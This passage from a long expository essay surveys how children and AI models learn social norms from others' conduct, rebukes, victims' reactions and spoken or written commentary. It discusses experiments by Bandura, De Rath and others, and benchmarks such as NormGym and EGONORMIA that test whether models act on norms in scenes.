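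A learner can hold back from an action without having any idea of a norm. In another experiment that Bandura describes, monkeys heard recorded distress cries whenever a second monkey touched a particular object, and afterwards they avoided that object, probably because they had learned that it was dangerous. Objecting when somebody else breaks a norm, as the three-year-olds did with Max, is better evidence that a learner has inferred it.

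A sanction also shows only that the person imposing it disapproves. Bandura points out that people who risk punishment to defend their rights often win admiration, and that unfair punishment can make observers behave worse. If the other diners glare at the woman for shaking her head at the man, she has probably misjudged what the group expects. A learner therefore needs a clip that continues long enough to show how people respond to the rebuke.

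### When a group's reactions and its actions point different ways

A rebuke is useful evidence of a norm only to an observer who expects people to rebuke those who break norms. The 11-month-olds that Köster and Hepach tested seemed to have something like this expectation. In one animated scene, two characters knocked a pair of balls together. A third character then did the same or did something else, such as throwing the balls into the air. The first two either smiled, said "hey" and moved towards the third, or scowled, said "arg" and turned away. The infants' pupils widened more when the two characters scowled at a third who had done the same as them or smiled at one who hadn't.

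An angry face or an unfamiliar action had no such effect by itself, so the infants weren't just reacting to something new. They also showed no surprise in control scenes where the balls moved by themselves and the characters smiled or scowled in response. But the infants saw each kind of control scene only once, and fewer of them provided usable data. The main result (p = 0.019) is also based on pupil size alone. The infants didn't look longer at the misplaced reactions, although Köster and Hepach had predicted they would.

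The characters didn't speak, so this is one of the closest experiments to footage that contains only conduct and visible reactions. However, the infants used the conduct to predict the reaction. A learner that uses a scowl to work out a rule has to infer which conduct provoked it, and the experiment didn't test whether infants can do that.

Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, gave three-year-olds both kinds of evidence. The 44 children watched videos of five adults getting toys out of unfamiliar boxes. Four of the adults, one after another, used a slow method with unnecessary steps, and the fifth used a quicker one. In some videos, the four then nodded and smiled, and one said, "Yes, that's a great way to do it!" In others, the four frowned and shook their heads, and one said, "No, that's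 not how you do it!" In the rest, the four didn't react. The table shows how often the children tried the group's slow method first when given three boxes of their own.

| How the group reacted to the quicker method | Boxes, out of three, on which children tried the slow method first |
|---|---|
| Approval | 2.91 |
| Disapproval | 2.81 |
| No reaction | 2.45 |
| No reaction, and children saw both methods equally often | 2.18 |

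The children copied what the group did, however it reacted. Those who saw the group praise the quicker method tried it about as often as those who saw the group condemn it. Turner and colleagues suggest that copying the majority is a sensible habit for a small child, because a method that several adults use is likely to be safe and to work.

But the conflict in this experiment was mild. The group's disapproval of the quicker method matched its actions, and its approval of that method did not imply that anything was wrong with its own. A stronger test would have the adults condemn what they themselves do, as many Americans who litter would condemn littering. Turner and colleagues avoided this because they thought it would look unnatural. The scores were also so close to the maximum that disapproval had little room to raise them, and each condition had only 11 children.

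Younger children do notice disapproval in some circumstances. Turner and colleagues describe an experiment by Repacholi and Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds watched an adult do something with an object, such as pull apart a toy dumbbell, and saw a second adult get angry about it. The children were then less likely to copy the action, but only if the angry adult could see them. They seem to have learned what would annoy this particular adult. A child who thought the action was wrong would also have had a reason to avoid it when the adult couldn't see.

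Whether actions or reactions are the better guide depends on what the learner is trying to find out. Four adults who all open a box the same way probably know how to open it, and their opinions of another method add little. In Cialdini's littered garage, an observer who judged by the floor would have been wrong about what people approve of, and could have learned a good deal from a single disapproving look. A learner that always preferred actions, as these three-year-olds did, would learn to open the box but would misjudge whether people approve of littering.

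### Victims and bystanders

In the 1980s the psychologist Judith Smetana observed toddlers at home and in day care and found that reactions differed with the kind of norm broken. Victims of moral transgressions, such as biting, cried, protested or hit back, and adults often drew attention to the harm. Reactions to conventional transgressions, such as eating spaghetti by hand, came mostly from adults, who told the child to stop or reminded him of the rule.

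Young children use the victim's reaction when they explain why an act is wrong. MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory* quotes a four-year-old who had just seen one boy hit another too hard. She knew that her preschool had a rule about hitting hard, but said it would be wrong even without the rule, "Because he could get hurt and start to cry."

Footage of reactions could therefore help answer Turiel's question about whether an act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it. A teacher who allowed children to eat with their hands would stop correcting them for it, but bitten children would still cry even if she allowed biting. A learner with footage from many classrooms could check whether adults' corrections of an act vary while victims' distress stays the same. If so, the act is probably wrong regardless of local rules.

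Distress is not a reliable sign of wrongdoing, though. Children cry when they lose a game, get an injection or have to give back somebody else's toy. A toddler who falls down the stairs cries too, but parents forbid climbing for the child's own safety. An adult's firmness doesn't reliably distinguish moral rules from safety rules either, because American mothers of one-year-olds tend to be insistent about both danger and hurting others. And many victims show no distress because they don't know they have been lied to or robbed.

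A victim's tears are also evidence of harm more than of a norm, since the victim would cry even in a group that approved of biting. To infer from someone's being hurt that the act was wrong, a learner needs a premise against hurting people, like the axioms that Olson wants engineers to supply. With that premise, seeing who cries and when can help it recognise the cases the premise covers. A bystander's correction is better evidence of what the group expects. In the cafeteria, a learner may see both kinds of evidence in a stare from the next table and a weary look from the worker who has to pick up the tray.

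### Silly rules with visible penalties

An AI model that follows a norm in a familiar setting may already have read about it. *NormGym* (Li and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by using "silly rules", a term from earlier research for arbitrary rules that a community enforces as seriously as useful ones. Human societies have many such rules, including rules about what to wear on one's head, and the earlier research found that they can help simulated groups coordinate and enforce norms. A model could not have read, for example, that people in one imaginary café must leave by the left door, so a model that reliably does so has probably learned the rule there.

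*NormGym* has 50 such rules, of four kinds:

- Access rules cover which doors, seats or areas agents may use.
- Procedure rules cover how or when they move, such as walking clockwise or moving only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination rules give the queue at a counter a particular shape, such as a zigzag or a staircase.
- Allocation rules divide up shared things, for example by reserving each seating area for agents with one colour of shirt.

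The tasks are simple, such as ordering at a counter and then leaving. In the final test, Li and colleagues arranged the entrances and goals so that the shortest route always broke the rule. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model reached both goals without breaking the rule, in the café where it had learned it.

| Kind of rule | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | Best human |
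|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Allocation | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in buildings it had never seen (51.3 percent), so what it learned wasn't tied to one floor plan. Four smaller, downloadable models all scored below 4 percent.

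The human figures come from 50 people, who each tried two rules from a random set of 25, so the best result for each rule is the best from about four people. Li and colleagues wanted to confirm that people could do the tasks, not to measure how well people usually do them.

### Why the models learned so little from others

Penalties in *NormGym* are easier to interpret than rebukes in a cafeteria. The red X appears whenever an agent breaks the rule and never otherwise, so a move without one must be allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol saw 173 unpenalized moves while it kept giving a mistaken rule about keeping a distance, and any one of them was enough to disprove that rule. The cafeteria newcomer can't infer that an act is allowed because nobody objects, since 70 percent of violations there pass without comment.

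Models nevertheless improved their beliefs mostly after their own violations, whereas children can also learn from other people's. Bandura cites an experiment in which children who watched others being punished later held back as much as the children who were punished. He adds that observers often learn faster than performers, particularly when learning a concept, because they can focus entirely on working out which actions succeed.

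The design of *NormGym* may explain part of the contrast. In the prompt, Li and colleagues told the model in writing when it had incurred a penalty, while the red Xs on other agents appeared in the picture. The model also had a record of only the last ten steps, plus a few older ones that involved penalties. The 173 moves were spread over 56 steps, so it could not have looked back over all of them at once. A model with a fuller record might learn more from others, which is worth testing before concluding that models lack the ability.

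A learner can treat a penalty either as something to avoid or as a message about what the community forbids. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, compares these two accounts of what people are doing when they teach, and favours the second. Li and colleagues' simplest agents show what can happen when a learner treats penalties only as something to avoid. Each was a small network that started with no knowledge and learned one rule by trial and error over a million steps. Without penalties, one version completed every task in the familiar café, but did so without a violation only 6.7 percent of the time. The researchers then took away 20 points for each violation and 5 for each collision, against the 10 points it earned for reaching a goal. The network now avoided penalties mainly by waiting, which took up 55 percent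 of its steps. Its task score fell to 10.7 percent, and its rate of rule-abiding success rose only to 8.0 percent.

The language models did form ideas about the rule, but often too many. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 percent were neither stated nor implied by the real rule. In one case it correctly worked out how to queue, then added that agents had to keep clear of the area around the queue. A model isn't penalized for obeying an imaginary ban, so penalties can't reveal the mistake. It can discover the mistake only by noticing that others enter the area freely, and these models neglected that kind of evidence.

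Irrelevant habits could also distort what a model inferred. GPT-5.6 Sol got worse on two rules when the other agents shared a habit, and both rules banned a particular door. In one of these tests, every agent paused after each step. The model explained the pauses as queueing and giving way, and failed to identify the ban.

Training improved individual parts of the skill more than overall performance. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on several exercises, then tested it on new rules of the same four kinds. Training it to pick the right rule from a list raised its success rate from zero to 3.9 percent, and training it to choose permitted actions raised the rate to 2.0 percent. Training it to judge whether another agent's move broke the rule left the rate at zero. Training it both to act and to judge produced the highest rate, 13.7 percent.

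The exercise in judging others did improve the model's judgment. On unfamiliar rules, it judged 79.9 percent of moves correctly after training, compared with 53.4 percent before training and 50 percent for guessing. But each question covered one particular move and came with a history of earlier events. In the full test, the model had to decide what to watch, revise its belief over 200 steps, and then act on it.

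Li and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any version of Gemini 4, and these newer models may well do better. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model could learn from the reactions in real footage. Every penalty in *NormGym* looks the same, appears immediately and marks the agent that broke the rule. In real footage, by contrast, a diner who disapproves of an abandoned tray may only glance at it and sigh after the man who left it has gone.

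## Adding spoken or written judgement to what is shown

If a diner sighs at an abandoned tray and mutters "He could have taken that back," a learner doesn't have to guess what the sigh was about. Psychologists have measured the effect of such remarks by showing children the same film and varying what an adult says about it.

### Prohibitions spoken over a film

*The Effects of Verbal Instructions on Imitative Aggression*, De Rath's 1963 doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, used one of Bandura's films of a man attacking an inflatable clown. The man sits on the clown and punches it, hits it with a mallet, kicks it and throws balls at it, then repeats the sequence. Twenty nursery-school boys watched while De Rath described the action neutrally. Another twenty watched while he voiced disapproval, with remarks such as "He shouldn't do that" and "Spartan Nursery School children wouldn't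 act that way." He also warned these boys that if they behaved like the man, he would take them back and they couldn't come again. Another twenty boys didn't see the film.

De Rath then frustrated the boys by letting them play with an electric train and other attractive toys for about five minutes before taking them away. Each boy spent the next 20 minutes in a room with the clown, the mallet, the balls and some other toys, while hidden observers recorded his behaviour every five seconds. Half the boys had De Rath in the room with them, and half had a woman they had just met. The scores in the table are roughly the number of five-second intervals, out of 240, that contained each kind of aggression.

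| What the boys saw and heard | Copied aggression, De Rath present | Copied aggression, woman present | Other aggression, all boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film with neutral remarks | 39.2 | 17.6 | 108.9 |
| Film with prohibitions | 4.8 | 2.2 | 110.8 |
| No film | 6.9 | 11.5 | 131.4 |

The prohibitions almost eliminated copying. The boys who heard them used the man's ways of attacking the clown no more than boys who had never seen those attacks. But they were just as aggressive in other ways, such as firing a toy gun, crashing cars, or punching the clown while standing up rather than sitting on it. With the woman in the room, they scored about twice as high on other aggression as the boys who had heard neutral remarks (123.6 against 62.1). They seem to have learned that certain acts were forbidden, but not a general rule against aggression.

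It isn't clear which of De Rath's words had the effect. "Spartan Nursery School children wouldn't act that way" describes what a group does and implies that the group expects the same of the boy. The threat to take him back gives him a reason to behave even if he sees nothing wrong with hitting a clown. De Rath predicted that the prohibitions would work less well in front of the woman, who had not given them, but found no significant difference. However, he had told the boys that he was only going to fix the projector, so they had no reason to think that the threat no longer applied.

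*The Effects of Verbal Warning on Imitated Aggression* (Offutt, 1982) tested a warning that was part of the film, which is closer to what a video model would receive. Pupils at a private school in California saw a peaceful film, an aggressive film, or the aggressive film with a warning not to copy it. The warning reduced copying. It seemed to work better with children who reasoned at a more advanced level, but that difference was not statistically significant.

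### Whether the words work when the adult has gone

In a study by Hicks (1968), children watched violence beside an adult. They behaved less aggressively straight afterwards if the adult had criticised the violence than if the adult had kept quiet, according to the review *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (Anderson and colleagues, 2003). *Parental Evaluative Mediation Used to Lessen Violent Television-Induced Aggressive Behavior* (Hilton, 1995) reports that approving comments made children more aggressive. The same pictures can therefore encourage or discourage imitation, depending on what somebody says about them. However, a child who holds back only while a disapproving adult is watching may have learned about the adult rather than a rule.

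But Hilton adds, citing Grusec (1973), that disapproval reduced aggression only while the adult stayed. Similarly, the 18-month-olds in Repacholi and Meltzoff's experiment avoided an action only when the angry adult could see them. De Rath's results don't show whether his prohibitions would have worked on a boy left alone, because an adult was always in the room with the clown.

One finding suggests that commentary can teach more than caution. Anderson and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Horton and Santogrossi in which children who had heard an adult criticise a violent programme were quicker to tell an adult that other children were fighting. Like the three-year-olds who corrected Max the puppet, they applied a standard to someone else's behaviour. That is better evidence that they had learned a norm than good behaviour under supervision, although they may only have learned that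 adults want to hear about fights.

Silence can also influence a viewer. In a 1999 study by Nathanson, children whose parents criticised violent television had less aggressive attitudes, while those whose parents watched it with them and said nothing had more aggressive attitudes than normal. The children may have taken silence for approval. Or parents who don't mind violence on television may also tolerate more violence at home.

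Talking about a film doesn't always help. Hilton showed violent scenes from *City Heat* to 38 preschoolers, who watched alone, with a silent parent, or with a parent who discussed the scenes with them. The children then played in groups for ten minutes, and aggression did not differ significantly between the three viewing conditions. With only about 13 children in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

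### Moral lessons in children's television

Television writers often put the commentary into the story by having characters treat someone badly, discover their mistake and say what they have learned. Young viewers often miss the lesson. For example, Mares and Acosta reported in *Be Kind to Three-Legged Dogs* (2008) that kindergarten children tended to take a story about accepting a three-legged dog as a lesson about dogs rather than about people who are different.

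*Learning Manners or Misbehavior* (LaMonica, 2023) reviewed ten later studies, six of which tested whether children learned positive social messages from television. The programmes generally did not change the children's behaviour, and many children struggled to say what the lesson was. In one of these studies, some of the 80 Dutch children watched an episode of *Clifford the Big Red Dog* about including others, either alone or with a friend, and the rest didn't watch it. Children who watched alone became no more inclusive. Six-year-olds who watched with a friend became less inclusive than those who hadn't seen the episode. The researchers suggested that these children took the friend's silence as approval of the bad behaviour on screen, but the group included few six-year-olds.

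The way episodes divide their time may also contribute. According to UC Davis' *Moral Lessons in Children's Television Programs May Require Extra Explanation*, a 12-minute story often contains nine minutes of exclusion or some other problem and three minutes or less of solution. If the problem is exclusion, a child who learns mainly from what the characters do has at least three times as much exclusion as inclusion to learn from. A video model trained to predict the next frames of such episodes would learn from the same proportions.

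Researchers have tried to fix this by adding explicit explanations. In a 2010 study by Mares and Acosta, 128 children aged four to six watched either an episode about inclusion or an unrelated one. Some heard a voice explain the lesson at points in the story, and they understood it more easily. Cingel and colleagues later found that about 30 seconds of literal explanation in a 12-minute story improved understanding, made children more willing to behave kindly and reduced prejudice against children with disabilities. It helped most with children who were poor at working out what other people think and want, and who would have the most trouble inferring the lesson from the characters' conduct.

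These improvements were mostly in what children understood, felt and intended, and there is less evidence that their behaviour changed. Huesmann and colleagues first tried teaching seven- and eight-year-olds that television isn't realistic, which changed neither their attitudes nor their aggression. A year later they had the same children write short speeches on why it is bad to copy television violence and read them out on camera. Four months later, the children's aggression had risen significantly less than a comparison group's. Composing an argument seems to have had more effect than hearing one, although the two attempts also differed in other ways.

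Another obstacle is that children don't always believe television applies to the real world. LaMonica describes a study in which 70 preschoolers watched a *Sesame Street* episode about fiestas in Guatemala. A week later they all remembered it, but only the five-year-olds could use it to help plan a party. Many had said that neither fiestas nor Spanish existed outside the programme.

De Rath's prohibitions probably worked so well because the boys had little to work out. He named the acts as they happened on screen, and the boys then encountered the same clown and mallet. A viewer who has to apply a story about a cartoon dog to a classmate in a wheelchair needs to know which features of the story matter, and a line of dialogue about being kind to everybody may not make that clear.

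### What models absorb from written judgement

A language model is trained on far more moral commentary than any child has heard. It can learn from this commentary which acts people criticise and which details change their verdict. For example, it should learn that criticism usually follows "shouting in a library" but not "shouting in a library because of a fire".

Around 2020 and 2021, researchers collected written moral judgements to train and test models. *Social Chemistry 101* paired everyday situations with rules of thumb that people had written about them, and *ETHICS* was a set of written scenarios for testing a model's moral judgement. Delphi, a 2021 model, learned from a large combined collection of judgements and gave verdicts on situations users described. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring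 Stories* that Delphi often gave biased verdicts because its data came partly from online forums, and that it didn't identify the norm behind a verdict.

General-purpose models soon became good at such questions without special training. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on 555 situations, which paired 37 acts, such as crying, flirting and chewing gum, with 15 settings, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 of the situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each situation five times, and the researchers averaged its estimates.

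They measured accuracy by mean absolute error, which is the average of

|rating − group average|

over the situations that a person or model rated. GPT-4.5 had a smaller error than every one of the 555 people. When the researchers rounded its answers to whole numbers, like those the people had given, it still beat 553 of them. Its estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the average ratings. Three models that the researchers tested that August did nearly as well, with Gemini 2.5 Pro beating 98.7 percent of the participants, GPT-5 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 percent.

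Part of this advantage arises because the models estimated what people would say on average, while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose half of a group rates kissing on a bus 2 and the other half rates it 8. The average is 5, so every person has an error of 3, while a model that answers 5 has no error, even though nobody in the group holds that view. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but defend the comparison, arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what their society thinks. That argument is reasonable for belching at a job interview, on which Americans largely agree, but less so for matters on which they disagree. The comparison would be fairer if people were also asked to predict the average.

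An average rating is also different from a norm. A score of 4.5 could mean that people disagree strongly or that hardly anyone cares, and somebody is likely to object only in the first case. The question also named the act, so the models didn't have to recognise it. A model could rate crying on a bus perfectly and still fail to detect that a passenger is crying, or fail to apply that judgement when it has to act.

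Strimling and colleagues conclude that models can learn sophisticated norms from text alone. The results make it likely that the models learned these norms mostly from text, but they don't prove it, because some of these models had other sources. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on images, audio and video as well as text, and developers commonly refine their models with people's ratings of the answers.

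The mistakes are informative about what text leaves out. These are six of GPT-4.5's ten largest.

| Situation | GPT-4.5's estimate | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 3.02 | 7.72 |
| Reading in church | 2.73 | 6.43 |
| Reading in class | 5.29 | 7.89 |
| Running at a football game | 7.77 | 4.55 |
| Reading on a downtown sidewalk | 7.64 | 4.45 |
| Kissing at the movies | 7.41 | 4.57 |

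Some of these may be disagreements about what the phrase means. Players are expected to run at a football game, but the people who rated it were probably thinking of spectators. Reading in church looks more like a gap in the written record. Churchgoers read from hymn books and prayer books every week, but people rarely write about it. A few hours of footage from church services would correct the estimate. Footage might also help with kissing at the movies, which people probably write about more often in romances than in complaints about other moviegoers.

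### What words supply that pictures lack

Reading a single written rule can be as informative as watching many people's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cafeteria puts up a notice about returning trays with probability 0.2 if its diners expect one another to return them, and 0.002 if they don't. Reading the notice then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 100, more than seeing four trays returned would. It raises a newcomer's probability that the norm exists from 0.2 to about 0.96. The 0.002 is the weakest assumption, because a manager may want the trays back even if none of the diners care.

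Words can also define the scope of a rule. A camera might record six people with small children leaving their trays without anyone objecting. These people may also all be sitting by the window, have arrived before noon, or be visitors rather than staff. Any of these traits could excuse them, and a learner needs more footage to tell which one does. The instruction "Visitors with small children, leave yours" identifies the exception, even for a learner that has never seen a child in the cafeteria.

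A reason helps the learner in situations that the rule's author didn't foresee. If diners should return their trays because only two people are on duty at lunch, the rule matters less at a banquet with 20 waiters, and a diner who can't reach the rack could still help by stacking her plates. De Rath's boys got hardly any reasons beyond the remark that the clown hadn't done anything, which may partly explain why the prohibitions didn't carry over to other kinds of aggression. A learner who knew that hitting was wrong because it hurts people would have applied the rule to classmates more readily than to a clown.

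Spoken or written judgement is most valuable for acts that the video never shows. After watching 600 diners leave one another's food alone, the newcomer knew about as much as he had learned from five returned trays, and only because he had an accurate idea of how often people would take food if nobody minded. He would not have needed that estimate if someone had told him, "Don't take other people's food." Nor would he need one to learn from a spoken or written rule against stabbing, poisoning, or handing a knife to a baby. Developers can show a robot examples of refusing requests to do such things, but they would need examples for each kind of hazard. A sentence can cover thousands of hazards that nobody has staged or filmed, although the robot must still recognise a case when it meets one.

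### What words distort

When people don't do what they recommend, a learner that hears the recommendation and sees the conduct has to decide what to make of the difference. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Bryan (1968) had 91 children watch an adult who either donated gift certificates to the needy or refused to. The adult also urged generosity, praised greed, or talked about something neutral. Left alone afterwards with certificates they had won in a bowling game, the children were more likely to donate if the adult had donated. What the adult had said made no difference to whether they donated, even when it contradicted what the adult did. How much the children gave was not significantly related to anything the adult did or said.

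Corriveau, Min and colleagues (2015), in *Do as I do, not as I say*, similarly found that preschoolers learned more about putting off a reward from what adults did than from what they said. Neither this result nor Bryan's contradicts De Rath's, because the remarks in his study were about somebody else's conduct and came with a threat, while the adult in Bryan's study discredited his own advice or made it unnecessary.

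Training can lead a model to learn what people do or what they recommend, depending on what it has to predict. A speech about generosity doesn't help a model predict video if the speaker is just as likely to keep the money afterwards, so the model learns from what the speaker does. A model trained to predict text learns what people recommend because it has to predict the speech itself. What people say may be better evidence of what their group approves of than what they do. For example, if an American drops a handbill in a littered garage and tells his children never to litter, his advice describes the norm correctly even though he broke it.

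People also overstate rules. A library's sign may read "No food or drink" while the librarian sips coffee beside it and lets readers drink from water bottles. Parents tell children never to talk to strangers, then prompt them to thank the bus driver. Rule-makers leave out exceptions because a short rule is easier to remember and harder to argue with, and they rely on everyone to know roughly when it doesn't apply. A learner that took the words literally would be stiff and sometimes rude. Footage can correct this error well because it shows people drinking water under the sign day after day without anyone objecting.

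The opposite error is to leave out what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme's reporting bias affects judgements as well as facts, since nobody writes that it is acceptable to read a hymn book in church. If a learner finds no written approval of an act, the act may be forbidden, unheard of, or too ordinary for anyone to comment on. Commentary also usually gives only one side. For example, the diner who complained about the trays wrote the notice, which leaves out that one man left his tray because he had a bus to catch.

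### Attaching words to a video dataset

Developers can add words to a video dataset by keeping the soundtrack, transcribing it, collecting the titles and comments that came with each clip, or having a language model write labels. The soundtrack and transcript include the judgements of people in the scene, titles and comments add those of uploaders and viewers, and a language model's labels reflect those of the many writers whose text the model was trained on.

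Keeping the soundtrack preserves the most information. It includes the tone in which somebody says "Excuse me", the laugh that turns an insult into a joke, and the half-second between an act and the "Hey!" that follows it, which helps a learner work out what provoked the objection. In the invented collection of 10,000 clips, discarding the sound would lose the 45 of 75 reactions to violations that were spoken. But most recorded talk has nothing to do with anyone's conduct. Editors also add music and laugh tracks, which supply reactions that nobody present had, and in a sitcom the added laughter rewards rudeness. The model must also be able to process sound, which many robot models trained on video can't do.

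A language model can read transcripts of speech with little compute, and a developer can search them. Searching 10,000 transcripts for "you can't" or "that's rude" takes seconds and is probably the quickest way to find open rebukes. A transcript loses tone, though, so a sarcastic "Oh, lovely" reads as praise, and it may not identify the speaker or the person addressed. Transcription fails most often where people are far from the microphone, talk over one another or are very young. De Rath had meant to score what the boys said to the clown, but had to drop the measure because the sound was poor and the raters couldn't understand the boys. Software would do better today, but errors can still be serious. Varimalla and colleagues suggested poor transcription as one reason the transcripts of Chinese television were useless to their model.

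Titles and comments are an attractive source of commentary because they often pass judgement. The title "Rude customer leaves mess for staff" identifies the violation, the violator and the victim. However, the person who wrote it may have been involved in the quarrel or wanted clicks, and may not have filmed what happened before. Averaging comments from many people removes individual quirks, as averaging ratings did in the study of 555 situations, but it can't remove a bias that all the commenters share. People who comment are angrier or more amused than those who don't, and many live far from the place in the clip, so their remarks may describe the norms of an online audience better than the norms of the people on screen. A developer can reduce this problem by recording where commenters come from, when known, and by treating disagreement among them as information instead of averaging it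 away.

Having a language model label the clips is the cheapest way to attach a judgement to all of them, including silent clips that nobody has commented on. The labels can also include the exceptions and reasons that people on film leave out. Labelling errors are the hardest to notice, because the labels are fluent and consistent. A labeller that rated reading in church as inappropriate, as GPT-4.5 did, would mark a whole congregation as misbehaving. A video model trained on those labels would learn to ignore its best evidence, which is that the whole congregation is reading. The labeller may also miss the reactions that matter. The models that Varimalla and colleagues tested in 2025 were poor at citing nonverbal evidence, and annotators often had to correct Gemini 2.0's judgements.

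Using several models as a check helps less than it seems to. Strimling and colleagues found that the errors of different companies' models were correlated, probably because the models had learned from much of the same writing. If two models each mislabelled 10 percent of clips independently, they would both be wrong about the same clip only 1 percent of the time. Correlated errors make that overlap larger, so a developer has less reason to trust the labels on which the models agree. People from the place where the footage was shot are a better check, even if they can label only a few hundred clips.

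The form of the label matters as well. Al Nahian and colleagues used *Goofus and Gallant*, an American comic strip in which one boy behaves badly and the other well. They asked people to describe the principle at stake in each of 772 comics, then sorted the answers into 13 categories, such as patience, politeness and respect. When other people read descriptions of 13 of the comics and picked a category, their first choice was right 13.9 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. A trained model given the text of 155 other comics got 32.3 percent right, and a version also given the pictures got 27.1 percent.

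The pictures could add little because the text already described each one carefully, and the gap between the versions is only eight comics. The more useful finding is that people did so badly. A boy who pushes to the front of a line is impatient, impolite and disrespectful, so three sensible labellers could give three different answers. A sentence such as "people in this shop expect others to wait their turn" avoids this problem, and a second labeller can check it against the clip.

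Developers should store each kind of spoken or written material separately and record who produced it. They can then train one version of a model on the silent footage, another with the soundtrack added and a third with the written labels. If only the third version returns its tray in the cafeteria, the labels made the difference, and the developers would then need to check whether people there agree with the labels.

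## Testing whether a model acts on the norms in a scene

An agent that has learned the norm about trays will return its tray in a quiet cafeteria, but so will an agent that only copies what most people do. To tell them apart, a tester needs scenes in which following the norm and copying the majority lead to different actions.

### Four checks for a learned norm

A learned norm should pass four checks that a copied habit would tend to fail.

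- Costly compliance. The agent follows the norm even when breaking it would be easier or more rewarding, for example when it is late and the rack is at the far end of the room.
- Transfer. It follows the norm in a setting that looks different, such as a cafeteria with a conveyor belt instead of a rack, and stops where the norm doesn't apply, such as a restaurant with waiters.
- Irrelevant habits. It doesn't copy things that everyone merely happens to do. If all the diners in its training footage tapped the table before getting up, it should return its tray without tapping.
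- Action as well as answers. It returns the tray without a reminder, and doesn't just say that people should when somebody asks.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each return their trays in 95 of 100 ordinary scenes. In 100 scenes where returning the tray is inconvenient, A returns it 30 times and B 85 times. The margin of error is about 9 points for A and 7 for B, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But a test with mostly ordinary scenes would hide this gap. If returning the tray were inconvenient in only 5 percent of scenes, A would score 91.75 percent overall and B 94.5 percent.

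B's 85 could still come from a persistent habit. To find out, the tester can move the same scenes, in which clearing the table has a downside, to a restaurant where waiters do it and nobody expects diners to.

| Trays carried away, out of 100 scenes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes in the cafeteria | 95 | 95 |
| Costly scenes in the cafeteria | 30 | 85 |
| Costly scenes in the restaurant | 28 | 15 |

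Subtracting the last row from the one above it measures how much each agent's conduct depends on the norm. The difference is 2 points for A and 70 for B. If B had carried its tray away 83 times in the restaurant, it would have scored no better than A.

A's result doesn't prove that it failed to learn the norm, since it may have learned the norm but given it little weight. People also comply less when it is inconvenient, so the fair standard for B is how often people return their trays in the same inconvenient scenes, not 100 percent.

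### Choosing the next action in a first-person clip

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models could choose the right action in everyday scenes. It uses 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, and asks 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what the camera wearer should do next. In one clip, somebody has a boot stuck in the mud. The wearer could step in to help, keep a distance and offer encouragement, find another route, or move to dry ground and let the person use the wearer's body as an anchor. The fifth option is always "None of the above". The best answer is to act as the anchor, which helps without getting a second person stuck. The model then picks the best reason from another list of five, and the main score counts only questions on which it gets both right.

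The wrong options are hard to rule out because each would be right in a slightly different scene. A language model generated them by changing details of the original situation, such as the wearer's role or intention, and proposing the best action for each altered version. Two people then had to agree on the best action for the original clip.

Models answered the questions under three conditions: with no information about the scene, with a written description of it, or with the video. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model got both the action and the reason right, for some of the models. Rezaei and colleagues did not report every combination of model and condition.

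| Model | No input | Text description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8 | – | 53.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | – |
| InternVL 2.5 | 15.3 | 32.7 | 15.1 |

People scored 92.4 percent, and always picking the same option would have scored 25.3 percent. Scores with no input are low partly because the researchers had removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the clip.

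Rezaei and colleagues conclude that language can't fully capture things like spatial relationships and visible emotion. The scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro fit that conclusion. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lighter model, wrote the descriptions, and a more capable model might have included more of what mattered. Reasoning ability also made a large difference. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did slightly better with the descriptions than GPT-4o did with the video. InternVL 2.5 did no better with the video than with neither video nor description.

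To find out why models failed, the researchers read the models' written reasoning on 100 of the tasks. More than 70 percent of the errors were normative, meaning that the model misjudged what was acceptable or which norm should take priority. Fewer than 25 percent came from misperceiving the scene. These two kinds of error are hard to separate when every wrong option suits a slightly different scene, because misreading the scene and misjudging the norm can lead to the same answer. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a gym session for a leg press exercise and chose to support the lift. A model's written reasoning also may not be what caused its choice.

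The test scores a model on whether it agrees with American annotators about which action is best. It covers many settings, but the model never has to act, and it gives up nothing by choosing the considerate option.

### Copying whoever is in view

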